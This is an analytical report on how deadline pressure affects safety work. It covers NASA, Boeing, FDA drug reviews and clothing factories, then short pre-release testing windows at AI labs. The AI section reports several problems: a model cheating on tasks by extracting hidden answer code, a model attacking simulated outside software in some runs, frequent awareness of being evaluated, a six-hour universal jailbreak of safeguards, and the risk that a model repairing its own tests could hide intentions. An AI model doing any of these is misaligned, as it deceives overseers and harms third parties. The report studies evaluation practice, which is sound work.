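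Two companies' attempts to escape the trap give some support to the model. The chemical company DuPont was spending 10–30% more on maintenance, relative to the value of its plants, than the best companies in its industry, but its plants ran 10–15% less of the time. It had cut planned maintenance, so mechanics spent their days fixing breakdowns. DuPont then used a simulation game to teach staff that extra maintenance makes results worse before it makes them better. Direct maintenance costs fell by an average of 20% at the plants that took part and rose by 7% at 23 comparable plants that did not. At a BP refinery in Ohio that used the same game, maintenance costs rose by 30% in the first six months. But the average time between pump failures eventually grew from 12 months to 58, and safety incidents fell to a quarter of their earlier level.

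These results are encouraging, but Repenning and Sterman do not report random assignment of plants to the programme, and the more willing plants may have joined first. BP also announced during the programme that it would close the refinery, which may have changed who stayed and how hard they worked.

### Columbia and the date of February 19, 2004

NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, seventeen years after Challenger. Foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank during its launch on January 16, 2003, and hit the left wing. The shuttle broke up on its return on February 1, killing all seven astronauts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes how the launch date of a different mission, more than a year away, contributed to the accident.

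NASA planned to launch Node 2, a module of the International Space Station, on February 19, 2004. The station was late and over budget, and NASA risked losing support in the White House and Congress if it missed the date. Managers thought the date was realistic when they adopted it in 2001. Then flights were delayed but the date stayed fixed, so the remaining work had to fit into less time. By late summer 2002, NASA needed to prepare and launch ten flights in less than 16 months.

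Everyone concerned knew that the target date for launching Node 2 was February 19, 2004. NASA headquarters sent managers a screensaver that counted down to it. In monthly briefings for Sean O'Keefe, the head of NASA, more than half the slides typically covered the days to spare before that launch. In September 2002, an email to planners moved four earlier launches and noted that the Node 2 date had not changed. A chart from December showed that the launch would most probably fall between March 19 and April 19, 2004, but still listed February 19 as the target.

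The same briefings show what NASA cut to save time. Managers reduced structural inspection requirements and the scope of some tests at the Kennedy Space Center, and skipped or deferred other tests they had previously called requirements. They also planned for staff to work through the winter holidays. Seven flight controllers lacked current certificates during Columbia's mission. The board could not tell whether managers had accepted this or had been too busy to notice.

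The most important decision concerned foam. The shuttle's design rules said that the tank should not shed debris, but it had done so since the first flight, after which NASA had to replace more than 300 heat-resistant tiles. Staff came to treat the damage as a maintenance job, much as they had treated the eroded O-rings. In October 2002, Atlantis's tank lost a piece of foam about 4 by 5 by 12 inches, from the same area as the piece that later damaged Columbia. NASA's photo analysts recommended classing the loss as an "In-Flight Anomaly", which required someone to resolve the problem, or show that it was harmless, before the next launch.

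When foam came off the shuttle's tank, the programme's managers classed the loss as an "action", a weaker label than they had given every earlier known loss from the same spot. They set the deadline for an answer at December 5, after the next shuttle's planned launch on November 10, and then let it slip until after Columbia's mission. At the review before the November flight, the manager of the tank project presented a chart stating that the tank was safe to fly and, wrongly, that the design of that part had not changed. NASA's safety office put the chance of no foam coming off the same area at 99%, but the accident investigation board later found that foam had come off it on about 10% of flights.

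Linda Ham, who led the management team during Columbia's last mission, had attended that review. With Columbia in orbit, she wrote in an email that the "rationale was lousy then and still is". The board found that most of her questions about the foam strike concerned the next flight.

These records establish that NASA fixed a date and cut safety work to meet it. It is less certain that the date caused the decision about foam, since the board wrote only that the Node 2 schedule "appears to have influenced" that decision. Managers had also long since stopped seeing foam as dangerous, and a long delay would have kept a crew on the space station beyond its 180-day limit. The board thought a more serious label might have changed how managers responded to the strike on Columbia, or kept Columbia on the ground. That is weaker than the 66% likelihood Australian investigators require before calling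 something a contributing factor.

The board's chairman, Harold Gehman, said that every manager had told investigators there was no schedule pressure, while every ordinary worker had described a lot of it (Cowing, 2003, *NASA Responds to the Columbia Accident Report*). The board sided with the workers. Its interviews with them mattered because charts of spare days could show what managers had cut, but not whether staff felt able to object.

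### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a flight-control program called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a wrong reading from a single sensor. When Boeing launched the MAX in 2011 to compete with a new Airbus model, it publicly told customers that deliveries would begin in 2017.

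The US House transport committee published its final report on the Boeing 737 MAX, written by its Democratic majority staff, in September 2020. The report lists production pressure first among its themes and describes efforts to cut costs and protect the schedule. Boeing's own records contained warnings. In a 2012 simulator test, a company pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the MCAS flight-control software activated wrongly, and judged the result catastrophic. In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory, emailed the head of the 737 programme to recommend halting production because exhausted staff were making mistakes, but Boeing kept the line running.

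Boeing also put off fixing a known fault. In 2017 it discovered that an alert meant to warn pilots when two sensors gave different readings did not work on most MAX aircraft. It planned to correct the software in 2020, kept delivering aircraft, and told the US aviation regulator only after the first crash. Indonesian investigators listed the missing alert among nine contributing factors.

The delivery date only partly explains the 737 MAX crashes. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required pilots to train in a simulator. Minutes of a 2013 meeting record a concern that presenting MCAS as a new function could lead to more certification work and training. Boeing would have had this reason to play down MCAS even with another year of development. Pierson's warning concerned the factory, while the crash investigators found the main faults in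 the design and in Boeing's assumptions about pilots. Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors, and none was a production deadline.

### The hindsight objection

Investigators work backwards from a disaster, and they will usually find a deadline because nearly every large project has one. If 90% of projects are under schedule pressure and the pressure does no harm, about 90% of failed projects will still have been under it. The Columbia board itself noted that aggressive schedules are often a sign of a healthy institution. Hindsight also makes warnings look clearer than they were, as Vaughan argues about the O-rings and the foam.

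Some people recorded the schedule pressure before the Columbia accident. In December 2002, the month before the shuttle's launch, a task force reviewing the space station warned of "significant risk" in the Node 2 schedule. Investigators therefore did not invent the pressure afterwards, but the task force was worried about missing the date and did not predict an accident.

Later warnings had mixed results. In observations published by SpaceRef, outside reviewers of NASA's preparations to fly again said that NASA had missed chances to deal with long-standing problems in how it was run. They acknowledged the advantage of hindsight but had written all their observations before the next launch, in July 2005. On that flight, a piece of foam nearly struck Discovery's wing. Early the next year, *NASA Propelled by Schedule Pressure, Report Says* described dangerous pressure to finish the station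 by 2010 and a redesigned tank that NASA had delivered before completing its safety tests. Discovery flew with a redesigned tank that July and returned safely. That one flight doesn't prove the warning wrong, just as earlier safe flights hadn't proved that foam was harmless.

Studies of ordinary working companies answer the objection better. Repenning and Sterman carried out more than a dozen detailed case studies in industries such as cars, chemicals and telecommunications, and they did not choose the companies because of an accident. Using interviews, observation and company records, they report seeing the same cycle of pressure, shortcuts and falling capability in almost every organisation. In all of them, engineers routinely kept serious design problems from managers for fear of punishment.

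This is good evidence that the cycle occurs even when no disaster follows. It is weaker evidence about accidents, because the studies mainly measured output, cost and quality. If almost every company under pressure takes shortcuts and few have disasters, the pressure alone can't predict which ones will. To find out how much a tighter deadline raises the risk, researchers have to compare the number of failures in similar work done under tighter and looser deadlines.

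## Measured effects of deadlines in other industries

Drug approval comes closest to that kind of comparison. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges a finished product from its test results before the public can use it, much as a lab's staff judge a model before launch. It has worked to legal deadlines since the 1990s. Researchers have also looked for the effects of targets and tight schedules on workplace injuries, software and clothing production. Most of them have difficulty telling whether rushed work failed because people rushed it or because it was harder to begin with and so ran late.

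### Legal deadlines for drug reviews

In the two decades before 1992, the FDA had no time limit for reviewing a new drug. That year, Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, under which drug companies pay fees that fund extra reviewers. In return, the FDA has to finish 90% of its reviews on time. The limit was six months for priority drugs, which promise an advance over existing treatments, and 12 months for standard drugs, which was cut to ten in 1997. If the FDA missed its targets, it risked losing tens of millions of dollars in fees. But once a drug's deadline had passed, the FDA had much less reason to hurry, because that drug could no longer count towards the target.

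In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues first checked whether the deadlines changed the timing of decisions. Using 1,034 drugs that the FDA approved between 1950 and 2008, they estimated the rate of approval in each month of review among drugs still waiting. For priority drugs under the new law, the rate was eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth, and by the eighth month it had dropped almost twelvefold. There was no such peak before the law. For standard drugs, the peak moved from 12 months to 10 when the deadline did, which is hard to explain by anything except the deadline.

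It is much less clear whether the drugs approved in the rush are more dangerous. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2008 that these drugs had more safety problems once on sale, and FDA staff challenged the finding in the same journal that year. The 2012 study covers a longer period. It compares drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at any other time. The pre-deadline drugs had 3.27 times the odds of a later boxed warning, the most serious kind on a US drug label, and 6.92 times the odds of a withdrawal for safety reasons. If 10% of the other drugs got a boxed warning, about 27% of the pre-deadline drugs would have got one.

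These estimates are very imprecise because withdrawals are rare. The published standard errors imply 95% confidence intervals of about 1.5 to 32 for withdrawals and about 1.2 to 8.7 for boxed warnings, so the effect could be modest or very large.

Carpenter and colleagues adjusted for the disease, the year, priority status, the company's experience and the number of earlier drugs for the same disease. They also repeated the comparison on matched groups of similar drugs. They acknowledge that this can't remove every hidden difference, since nobody assigned approval dates at random. The bias could go either way, because the comparison group includes both drugs approved in month five, which were probably easy cases, and drugs that took until month 14, which were probably hard ones.

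There is some evidence of how deadlines might cause harm. FDA reviewers settle a drug's label, including its doses and warnings, at the end of the review. In a 2003 survey by the US health department's inspector general, FDA staff complained of having to rush this step. Carpenter and colleagues also found that drugs reviewed under the deadline law were less likely than earlier drugs to go before a committee of outside experts. Drugs approved just before a deadline seemed even less likely to go before a committee, but that difference was statistically significant in only one of two models.

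### The dispute over the drug data

In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied that the 2012 data contained clear errors and that the analysis left out other obvious differences between the drugs that could explain the result. After they cleaned the data and accounted for such differences, the link was neither robust nor statistically significant. The three and two co-authors then analyzed the FDA's internal records in *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors* (Schick, Miller and colleagues, 2017). According to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, they found that how close each approval came to the review date did not predict later problems.

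A separate team, Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017), in *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, did find a link in the same year.

| Study | Drugs | Problems counted | Result for approvals near the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carpenter and colleagues | 337, approved 1993–2007 | Boxed warnings and safety withdrawals, separately | Odds 3.27 and 6.92 times as high |
| Schick, Miller and colleagues | 219, submitted from November 1997 and launched before the end of 2009 | Boxed warnings and safety withdrawals | No association |
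| Downing and colleagues | 222, approved 2001–2010 | Withdrawals, boxed warnings and FDA safety communications, combined | 1.90 times as many events |

The studies may disagree partly because the teams counted different events. The FDA's records contained only 11 withdrawals and 30 drugs with new boxed warnings, and with so few cases a study can easily miss a moderate effect. Downing and colleagues had 123 events, but 59 were safety communications, which can concern milder problems, and only three were withdrawals. Their confidence interval, 1.19 to 3.05, is much narrower than the ones in the 2012 study. Together, the studies make a moderate increase in safety problems plausible, but they don't establish a sevenfold increase in withdrawals.

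Schick, Miller and colleagues go further and suggest that reviewers could not have predicted these problems from the data they had. If so, another month of review would not have helped. But they base this on facts that are easy to count, such as the number of patients in the trials. Those facts can't show whether a reviewer with more time would have noticed something in an application that can run to 100,000 pages.

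Downing and colleagues also found that drugs reviewed in under 200 days later had safety events at less than half the rate of drugs with longer reviews. The most likely explanation is that good, simple applications go through quickly. If so, review length is a poor measure of the pressure on reviewers, and simply comparing short reviews with long ones would wrongly suggest that haste makes drugs safer.

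### Deadlines that nobody set

*Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) examines how drug approvals cluster around dates with no legal force. December would have about 8% of approvals if they were spread evenly, but it had 15% in the US and 21% across the EU, the UK, Japan, China and South Korea. Approvals also rose at the end of each month, before Thanksgiving in the US but not elsewhere, and before Lunar New Year in Asia but not in the US or Europe. A formal quota is an unlikely explanation, at least in the US, because the FDA's reporting year ends in September. Cohen and colleagues think regulators want to finish pending work before a break.

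Drugs approved in December had about 20% more reported adverse effects than other drugs for the same disease approved in the same year. With full controls, the US estimate is significant only at the 10% level, and its 95% interval runs from roughly zero to 50%. The European estimate is more precise, with an interval of about 6% to 32%. December drugs also had more reported adverse effects in years when December accounted for a larger share of approvals. In the US, a rise of nine percentage points in that share was associated with about 10% more reported adverse effects per drug.

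This design is attractive because Thanksgiving has nothing to do with how dangerous a drug is. Regulators could still save their hardest cases for the end of the year, but Cohen and colleagues found that drugs approved in December were no more novel in their chemistry or biological target. Companies might also time weak applications to reach a busy reviewer in December, but US drugs whose legal review period was due to end that month had no more reported problems than others.

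The weak point is the outcome measure, which counts reports of adverse effects. Doctors, patients and manufacturers report only some of these effects, and a widely used drug collects more reports than a rarely used one even if it is safer. The US result holds after controlling for market size. Still, a report records only a suspicion that a drug caused harm, and the patient may have fallen ill for another reason.

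Cohen and colleagues estimate that rushed drug reviews cause between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year in the US and EU. The lower figure starts from 77 December approvals a year and about 1,200 adverse-event reports per drug. An extra 20% comes to roughly 18,500 reports, and 7.6% of US reports involve a death, which gives 1,400 deaths. The calculation assumes that a slower review would have prevented all of these deaths. It also leaves out patients who benefited from getting a drug earlier, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge, so it can't show whether the rush did harm on balance.

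A tired regulator may approve a drug rather than reject it because, as Cohen and colleagues point out, everyone can count approvals, but nobody sees the injuries that a rejection prevented. Companies and patient groups also protest against rejections immediately, while the harm from a bad approval may take years to appear.

### Earnings targets and software schedules

A financial target can put pressure on a workplace much as a deadline does. Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety*, used injury records from US workplaces and found higher injury rates at companies that met or just beat analysts' profit forecasts than at companies that missed them or beat them comfortably. The first group also tended to have heavier workloads and unusual cuts in discretionary spending.

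This is useful evidence that managers under pressure may save money in ways that reduce safety, but weaker evidence of how much harm a target does. Companies that missed their forecasts had a target too, and may have tried just as hard to reach it. Cutting safety spending also raises profit, so some companies may have been in the "just met" group because they made the cuts.

In a software experiment reported in *Time Pressure*, Mäntylä, Petersen and colleagues (2014) had 54 people review requirements and write test cases, with and without time pressure. People under pressure got more done for the time they spent, with no statistically significant drop in how well they did the task. The researchers conclude that moderate pressure for limited periods can be useful when the work is well structured and straightforward.

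That result is a counterexample to the idea that any deadline damages quality. It fits the capability trap, in which repeated pushes cause the damage. But a sample of 54 could easily miss a small loss of quality, and a short exercise can't show what happens to a team after months of rushing. Testing a new AI model for dangerous abilities is also rarely straightforward, because testers may not know what to look for.

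### Price and lead time in clothing factories

Buyers can pressure a supplier without ever seeing the result. Clothing factories sometimes pass an order to another factory without telling the brand, which then cannot check whether the building is safe. The danger became widely known in April 2013, when the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed 1,129 people. Major brands whose clothes were made there said they had not placed orders with its factories.

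*Can Brands Claim Ignorance?* (Caro, Lane and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca) examined 32,477 orders at 226 factories over eight months in 2013 and 2014. The data came from a middleman whose staff inspected every order and noted where the work was actually done. Factories had subcontracted 36% of the orders without authorisation. They didn't know that anyone was keeping a record and faced no penalty, so they had little reason to hide the subcontracting from the inspectors.

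When a buyer paid 25% less than the factory's usual price for that type of garment, the chance of unauthorised subcontracting rose by 3.3 percentage points, or about 9% of the average rate. Caro and colleagues compared orders within the same factory, so permanent differences in honesty between factories can't explain the result.

Caro and colleagues also found that factories were more likely to subcontract orders without authorisation when lead times were longer, the opposite of what they had expected. Each extra day between order and delivery was associated with a rise of about 0.09 percentage points in that likelihood. An order for basic clothing with a six-month lead time was 18% more likely than average to end up at an unauthorised factory. They suggest that this is because simple garments tend to have long lead times, and small informal workshops can make a plain T-shirt but not a complicated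 dress. They also suggest that managers may forget about an order placed months ago until the deadline is close.

In surveys that Caro and colleagues cite, suppliers do blame short lead times. Most said that 30–50% of their orders didn't allow enough time, and 31% turned to subcontracting. The order records are better evidence than the surveys because suppliers may prefer to blame the buyer, but the records include few rush orders. The average lead time was 110 days, and only 5% of orders had six weeks or less, so the study provides little evidence about the effects of extremely short deadlines. It also doesn't measure injuries, and the use of unauthorised factories can't stand in for them because some of those factories are safe.

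The strongest predictor of whether a factory would pass an order on was whether it had done so with the previous one. If it had, it was about 31 percentage points more likely to do so again. A model using past behaviour and order details correctly predicted more than 82% of later cases, which makes it harder for a buyer to say that nobody could have known.

### What carries over to AI labs

The software experiment best separates time pressure from task difficulty, because the researchers chose who had to hurry, but its stakes were low. The holiday comparison is probably the best of the studies of real safety decisions. The legal deadline provides convincing evidence that people move decisions to meet a date, but weaker evidence about the harm that follows. In the clothing data, lead time varies with the type of garment, so the price result is more reliable than the lead-time result.

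The December surge is the finding that applies most easily to AI labs. Regulators hurried to meet dates even though missing them carried no formal penalty, so a lab's staff may well do the same for a launch month that their own executives picked. The pressure could be stronger at a lab, which, unlike a drug regulator, sells the product it reviews. But a lab can move its own date if a test goes badly.

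The effect of deadlines is harder to measure at AI labs because a lab can choose a release date after seeing how the model performs, whereas the FDA's time limit was fixed before a review began. A lab may give a model with few problems an early date and a model with many problems a late one. Comparing fast and slow releases would then make rushing look harmless, as comparing short and long drug reviews does. Launches tied to an annual developer conference would be a better test, because the company picks the date long before anyone knows how the model will perform. Researchers would also need the original planned date of every delayed release, which labs seldom publish.

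Counting the harm is a bigger obstacle. If 10% of unhurried releases led to a serious incident and hurrying doubled that to 20%, a researcher would need about 200 releases of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. That is far more major models than any lab has produced. Usage would also skew incident reports, as it does drug reports, because a model with a billion users will attract more reports than a safer model with a million.

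Skipped work is easier to count than harm. Carpenter and colleagues could check whether a drug had gone to an expert committee without waiting years to see whether it hurt anyone. For an AI model, the equivalents are the number of days testers had, the tests the lab planned and then dropped, and whether anyone tested the version customers received.

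## How testing time is cut at AI labs

No AI lab publishes a log of which testers had which version of a model, and for how long. Outsiders must infer this from system cards, evaluators' reports and people who talked to journalists, mostly anonymously. Nearly all of the evidence concerns OpenAI and Anthropic. It is enough to show that external testers often get about a week or less, and that labs also save time in ways that a count of days doesn't capture.

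### From six months to one week

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Testers later told the Financial Times that they had six months to test the model and found some of its worrying abilities only after two months, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025). The blogger miclchen notes in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* that OpenAI began recruiting outside experts in August 2022. This fits the testers' account, but OpenAI did not state how long any of them had access.

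OpenAI's leaders gave GPT-4o a much tighter schedule, with a launch date in May 2024. The model was the company's first big chance to apply its new safety framework for catastrophic risks. Three people familiar with the matter told the Washington Post that safety staff felt pressed to hurry the tests to meet the date. The Post reports that testers squeezed the evaluations into a single week despite complaints from employees. Before the testing began, OpenAI had already invited staff to a launch party.

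A member of the team that ran the tests confirmed the one-week testing window, which makes this the best-documented case of its kind. He thought a week was long enough to complete the tests but admitted the timing had been "squeezed". In April he had discussed the problem with company leaders, and they agreed that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version that the team had already tested. The team rehearsed for the tests and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned the internal group that advises on the results to expect little time for analysis.

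The fallback plan was sensible because it let OpenAI keep its launch date and still react to a bad result, but it could help only if a week of testing was long enough to find one. Employees had expected the model to pass, and many objected mainly to OpenAI treating its new safety process as an afterthought. A spokeswoman said the company "didn't cut corners" and promised more time in future.

The single week covered only the tests for catastrophic risks. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* reports that more than 100 outside red-teamers had access to snapshots of the model from early March to late June 2024. They therefore had about ten weeks to test it before the launch, while OpenAI was still changing it, and they were still testing six weeks after the launch.

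In April 2025, eight people who worked at OpenAI or tested its models told the Financial Times that they now had days for work that used to take months. One person testing o3, a model OpenAI was about to release, called the change "reckless". The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that the sources blamed competition with Meta, Google and xAI.

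The published record on o3 suggests a less drastic cut. METR wrote that it had worked on o3 and the smaller o4-mini for three weeks. OpenAI's system card gives 15 days, which agrees if OpenAI counted working days. Some testers may well have had only days, but the sources are anonymous, so outsiders can't check which tests they were running. GPT-4's six months are also a generous baseline, because testers in 2022 were still learning how to examine such a model, and later teams could reuse much of what they learned.

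### How long external evaluators get

miclchen collected the access times that labs and evaluators have published. The list has weaknesses, because the blogger compiled it with Claude Opus 4.6 and only spot-checked the result, and it leaves out every model for which nobody gave a time. The table below takes its entries for METR, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute in 2025 and 2026. The last two rows come from METR (2026) and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

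| Model | Date | Evaluator | Time stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | Most of the work in one week |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks of work; access began four weeks before release |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK institute | Access began 7 days before release |
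| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | Apollo | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK institute | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Apollo | First checkpoint 12 days before release; length of access not stated |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | METR | Not stated |
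| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Apollo | 3 days |

Charnock and colleagues point out that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Of the evaluations with a stated time, only the GPT-5 evaluation could have met that standard. METR received its first checkpoint on July 10, 2025, 20 business days before the release, but it is unclear whether it had access the whole time.

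These figures are better support for the complaint that testing windows are short than for the complaint that they are shrinking. METR's windows grew from about one week in February 2025 to three weeks that summer. The UK institute never had more than eight days in the cases listed. Apollo had three days with Astra, which fits what testers told Axios in July 2026, that they were getting days instead of weeks. But a dozen entries from two labs are too few to establish an industry trend.

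OpenAI delayed Astra to strengthen its protections, yet Apollo had only three days to test it. The short window may therefore have had causes other than the launch deadline, such as a late final version or too few staff to support the testers.

Evaluators can avoid the problem by scheduling assessments independently of launches. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models during a four-week assessment. No release had to wait for the result. But a model finished a month later would have missed the assessment, so a periodic review can't replace a check on each new model.

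### Slow access and confidential terms

A tester with seven days may get much less than seven days' work done. According to Axios, researchers often share one connection to the model with other testers, and the lab caps the number of requests. They soon hit the cap and can't run large tests before the release. Apollo had high-speed access to Astra for only two of its three days. It also lacked access to the written reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, and had to compare some of its results with those of an older model, GPT-5.5.

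METR had broader access to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI provided the final checkpoint, the model's unedited reasoning and a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards. In return, METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its published account. METR understood that the staff would check only for confidential information, and it changed no conclusions because of their review. But it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight, because OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that rested on private information.

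METR doesn't accept payment for these evaluations, although labs give it free use of their models. Its web page *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 12 model evaluation reports that it produced with developers between March 2023 and September 2026, only two of them from 2026.

### Testing a version that customers won't get

Labs can also save time by letting testers start before the final version is ready. METR tested an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5, and the UK institute tested an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the Financial Times report, a former OpenAI technical employee called the practice bad, and OpenAI replied that its checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models.

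Evidence from another lab suggests that this reply needs checking each time. Anthropic tested several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 for its system card and found that some did better on tests of chemical, biological and nuclear knowledge, while others did better on hacking or independent work. It counted the highest score that any snapshot achieved. This is cautious when measuring dangerous abilities, where the main risk is underestimating them. It would not work as well for safeguards, because a filter that blocked an attack in March may not block the same attack after engineers change the filter in April.

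In April 2026, experts at the UK institute took only six hours to find a way round GPT-5.5's safeguards that worked across many kinds of request (a universal jailbreak). OpenAI changed the safeguards, but Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the institute could not properly test the final configuration. OpenAI said its external red-teamers had confirmed that the final version blocked every serious hacking jailbreak they had verified.

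Even a short period of testing, such as these six hours, can reveal an important flaw. But a schedule also needs spare time after the tests end, because if it allows only one round, the last fix goes unchecked.

### Fewer attempts to draw out a model's ability

A model's score depends on elicitation, the work testers do to get its best performance. They write better instructions, give the model tools, and build a scaffold, which is software that organises its work over many steps. In one automated test, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 performed more than twice as well with an experimental scaffold as with the standard one. A team without time to build the experimental scaffold would have missed more than half of the ability.

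Testers can also fine-tune a model, training it further on specialised examples, to see what a determined misuser could make it do. OpenAI had committed to running such tests for dangers like biological weapons. The tests require custom data and outside experts. The Decoder reports that OpenAI had run them only on older, less capable models. The safety report for o3-mini gave a fine-tuning result for GPT-4o but none for newer models. OpenAI replied that no standard requires fine-tuning, and that the company follows best practice and documents its methods.

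Sometimes an evaluator decides that a shallow test isn't worth reporting. Apollo received two checkpoints of Claude Opus 4.6 in late January 2026 but gave no formal assessment, because the experiments it thought necessary would have taken a significant amount of time. A reader who sees only that Apollo had access might assume it found nothing wrong.

### Late, missing and corrected system cards

Writing up the tests also takes time, and a lab can put it off until after the launch. OpenAI launched GPT-4o on May 13, 2024 and published the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) on August 8, 87 days later. Until then, people used the model without a full public account of its testing. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model.

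A lab can also publish the card on time but leave an important part for later. Anthropic had promised a separate report on sabotage risk for each model more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, partly because its usual tests could no longer clearly rule out dangerous research abilities. It prepared the report on Opus 4.6 before the launch on February 5, 2026, but published it on February 10. The delay was short, and Anthropic's staff could presumably use the report when they approved the release. The outside review, by METR (2026), came in March.

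OpenAI published Astra's card on the day of the release, September 3, 2026, and then revised it several times. On September 9 it added detail about the limits of its alignment tests, and on September 22 it corrected health scores that a misconfigured test had distorted. A card published at release with dated corrections is more useful than a polished card published three months late, because outsiders can start checking it immediately. A late or corrected card does not prove that the lab rushed the tests.

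### How much automation can make up for

OpenAI's main answer to the Financial Times was that automated testing had made its work more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who leads its safety systems, said the company had "a good balance" of speed and thoroughness.

Suppose a flaw turns up at random, on average once every 60 days of testing. The chance of missing it in *t* days is *e*<sup>−*t*/60</sup>. If automation multiplies the testing done each day by *k*, the chance becomes *e*<sup>−*kt*/60</sup>.

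| Length of testing | Chance of missing the flaw | With ten times the testing per day |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 95% | 61% |
| 7 days | 89% | 31% |
| 28 days | 63% | 1% |
| 180 days | 5% | Almost zero |

Ten times the effort makes a week of testing much more effective, but still far less effective than six months. To match 180 days of testing, a team would have to do about 26 times as much per day if it had seven days, and 60 times as much if it had three. A computer can easily run some tests 26 times as fast as a person can. The 60-day figure is only an illustration, loosely based on the two months it took testers to find some of GPT-4's abilities. A week of ordinary testing would have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of missing a flaw that turns up once a day, so a shorter window mainly reduces the lab's chance of finding rare or well-hidden problems.

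Automation is also good at finding some rare problems. Before launching Astra, OpenAI used 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff to simulate how the model would behave, and had another model check the results. The checker flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 cases, or 0.063%. A person reading 50 tasks a day would need almost three years to read all 54,218.

The calculation assumes, however, that faster tests can find every kind of flaw. If a third of the flaws have no automated test, so only people can find them, a week with ten times the automated testing would miss 50% of all flaws instead of 31%. Even unlimited automated testing would miss 30%, because people would have only seven days to look for the remaining third.

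Preparation time further reduces the benefit of extra computing power. If testers spend the first five days of a week building a test, they have only two days to run it, and running it at ten times the usual speed still leaves a 72% chance of missing the flaw. If the test takes eight days to build, they can't run it that week, however much computing power they have.

When the UK institute tested Astra, a new test revealed behavior that repeating the old ones, however quickly, would have missed. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes the institute's existing simulations, in which a model works as a research assistant at an AI lab and could sabotage safety research. Astra did not sabotage anything in the unprompted version of these. The institute also built a new simulation of a difficult hacking exercise, based on recent incidents with other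 models. When the instructions didn't mention whether internet access was allowed, Astra attacked simulated outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs.

Astra often considered in its reasoning that the exercise might be a simulation, and it might behave better if it thought the targets were real. The institute was still running experiments to test this when the card came out. OpenAI also reports that Apollo saw Astra mention being evaluated in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on the model's effort setting. Apollo concluded that, because Astra was so often aware of being evaluated and the testing window was so short, the low rates of misbehaviour it had measured were not substantial evidence either way.

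More test runs can't settle a disagreement about how to score them. METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. The model cheated often, for instance by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. Counting the cheating as failure gave about 11 hours, counting it as success gave more than 270, and leaving out those attempts gave 71. METR considered none of these figures robust and had to rely partly on the general trend in AI abilities and on benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied.

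Uplift trials are also hard to shorten. A lab can recruit more participants, but each one still needs the same time to do the task, and each expert still needs the same time to read the results and argue about what they mean. Red-teaming is easier to speed up by hiring more specialists, as long as they don't all try the same attacks.

Rushing can also make automated tests less trustworthy. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, under the heading "On evaluation integrity under time pressure", Anthropic disclosed that its staff had used the model extensively to repair the software testing it and to analyse the results. A model with bad intentions could have used that access to hide them. Anthropic did not think this was a significant risk with Opus 4.6 because it had found no sign of such intentions. However, that finding came partly from the same evaluation process. Anthropic also warned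 that teams on compressed timelines may accept code changes they don't fully understand. The card does not identify who or what set the timeline.

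## How launch decisions weigh test results against the date

After testing, a lab has to decide whether the results are good enough to launch the model. Delays and cancellations show more about what would stop a launch than on-time launches do. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI slowed one model and cancelled another, and Anthropic put off training its next one.

### Who can stop a release

Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, a Safety Advisory Group of company staff reviews the test results and planned safeguards and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone acting for him, decides and can reject the advice. The board can reverse that decision. Under commitments OpenAI made to the attorneys general of Delaware and California in October 2025, the board's Safety and Security Committee can also halt a release that the framework would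 allow.

At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer rules on the test findings, and the chief executive answers to the board. Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework leaves approval to the appropriate governance body within the company, without naming one person who would be accountable for a bad launch.

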